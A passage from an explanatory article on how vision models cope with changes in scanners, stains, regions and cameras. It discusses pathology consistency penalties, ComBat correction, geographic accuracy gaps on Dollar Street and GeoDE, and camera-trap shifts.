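Henriksen and colleagues did not change the large networks, only the training of the small model that makes the prediction. They added one penalty for differences between the scores of two scans of the same tissue, and another for differences between their vectors. Agreement between versions rose above 93% for six of the eight networks. In a second task, predicting whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the penalties raised Virchow2's agreement from 80% to 97% and its AUC from 0.63 to 0.73. The rise in AUC is strong evidence that the scanner's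 signature was harming predictions, because suppressing it would not have improved accuracy if the model had recorded it without using it. Some of the gain may still come from a general benefit of the extra constraints.

Simpler corrections are less effective. Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat, a standard method for removing each hospital's average and spread from the vectors, and the score fell in 34 of 48 comparisons. If one hospital treats most of the malignant cases, its average differs partly because of the disease, so the correction can easily remove some of the disease signal too.

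### Household objects around the world

Home photographs should suit web-pretrained models much better than tissue images do. Dollar Street has 38,000 pictures of household objects from 54 countries, chosen to cover a range of incomes and regions, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six regions. Households took and labelled the pictures. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models on both datasets, from small ImageNet networks to CLIP models trained on two billion pictures.

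Each extra point on ImageNet came with a gain of 1.46 points on ObjectNet but only 0.53 on Dollar Street. The regional gap did not narrow either. ResNets had an average gap between Europe, where models did best, and Africa, where they did worst, of 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE. The best CLIP model had gaps of 17.0 and 6.5. Richards and colleagues report that the Dollar Street gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

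The tripling of the gap is weaker evidence of a growing handicap than it seems, because a model that recognises almost nothing has almost no gap. In an invented example, a weak model gets 10% in Europe and 5% in Africa. A better model with the same handicap on the logit scale would get 50% and 32%, so the gap would grow from 5 points to 18. Accuracy on Dollar Street is low enough for this to matter, since an ordinary vision transformer scored 23% there.

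GeoDE is better evidence that scale has not removed the problem. The same transformer scored 65% on it, and above 50% a constant handicap should produce a smaller gap in points as accuracy rises, yet CLIP's gap was larger than the ResNets'. Across all the models, though, ImageNet accuracy did not predict the GeoDE gap in either direction, and the error bars on the effect of data and model size were wide. The comparison also ends in 2023, so it leaves out SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder.

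A little representative data did much more. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the transformer on Dollar Street pictures:

| | Dollar Street accuracy (%) | Dollar Street gap (points) | GeoDE accuracy (%) | GeoDE gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 23.5 | 17.1 | 65.4 | 4.9 |
| After | 76.8 | 5.5 | 77.0 | 1.6 |

Much of the jump in Dollar Street accuracy may come from learning that collection's categories, which ImageNet's class names fit poorly. The smaller gap is harder to explain this way. Accuracy before and after retraining was about equally far from 50%, so a constant handicap would have left the gap in percentage points nearly unchanged. Results on GeoDE also improved, although the retraining used none of its pictures. The network evidently had most of the features it needed to recognise a stove in an African home, but its last layer did not connect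 them with the right label.

DINOv2, which was trained on an automatically curated collection, had the smallest GeoDE gap of all the models, at 2.5 points, despite its modest size, but its gap on Dollar Street remained large.

### Instruments and scenes

Whether web data helps depends first on whether the web has the relevant pictures. It has millions of drawings, and CLIP recognises drawings. It also has plenty of pictures of household objects, but earlier studies cited by Richards and colleagues found that too many of them come from Western countries. Satellite images with land-use captions are scarce, and a model is unlikely to learn from a general web crawl how one hospital's stain differs from another's.

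It also matters whether the instrument or the scene has changed. A new scanner changes the whole image but not the tissue, so researchers can scan one slide twice and train a network to give the same answer for both scans. Adding slides from more hospitals is slower, because each slide usually comes with only one stain and one scanner. A change of stain falls between a change of instrument and a change of scene, because laboratories normally stain neighbouring slices instead of the same one, so the tissue differs slightly too. In tests that included stains and scanners left out of the training, networks trained with SPECTRA matched tissue across scanners more than 99% of the time but across stains only 88% to 93% of the time.

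Researchers still disagree about whether scanners or staining matters more in practice. The soft-tissue study describes the scanner as a dominant cause of lost accuracy, while Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that points to staining. Three of the five hospitals in Koh and colleagues' data use the same scanner, according to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026).

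Nobody can take matched pictures of a family's kitchen as it would look in two countries, where the stove may have a different shape or stand outdoors, so a model needs pictures from homes of both kinds. A new camera trap changes both how pictures are taken, through its lens, angle and night lighting, and what they show, through the vegetation and mix of animals. Two cameras on one tree could supply matched pictures for the first kind of change. The second calls for pictures from many places, but the WILDS training set already draws on more than 200 cameras, and the standard model still lost a third of its score at new ones.
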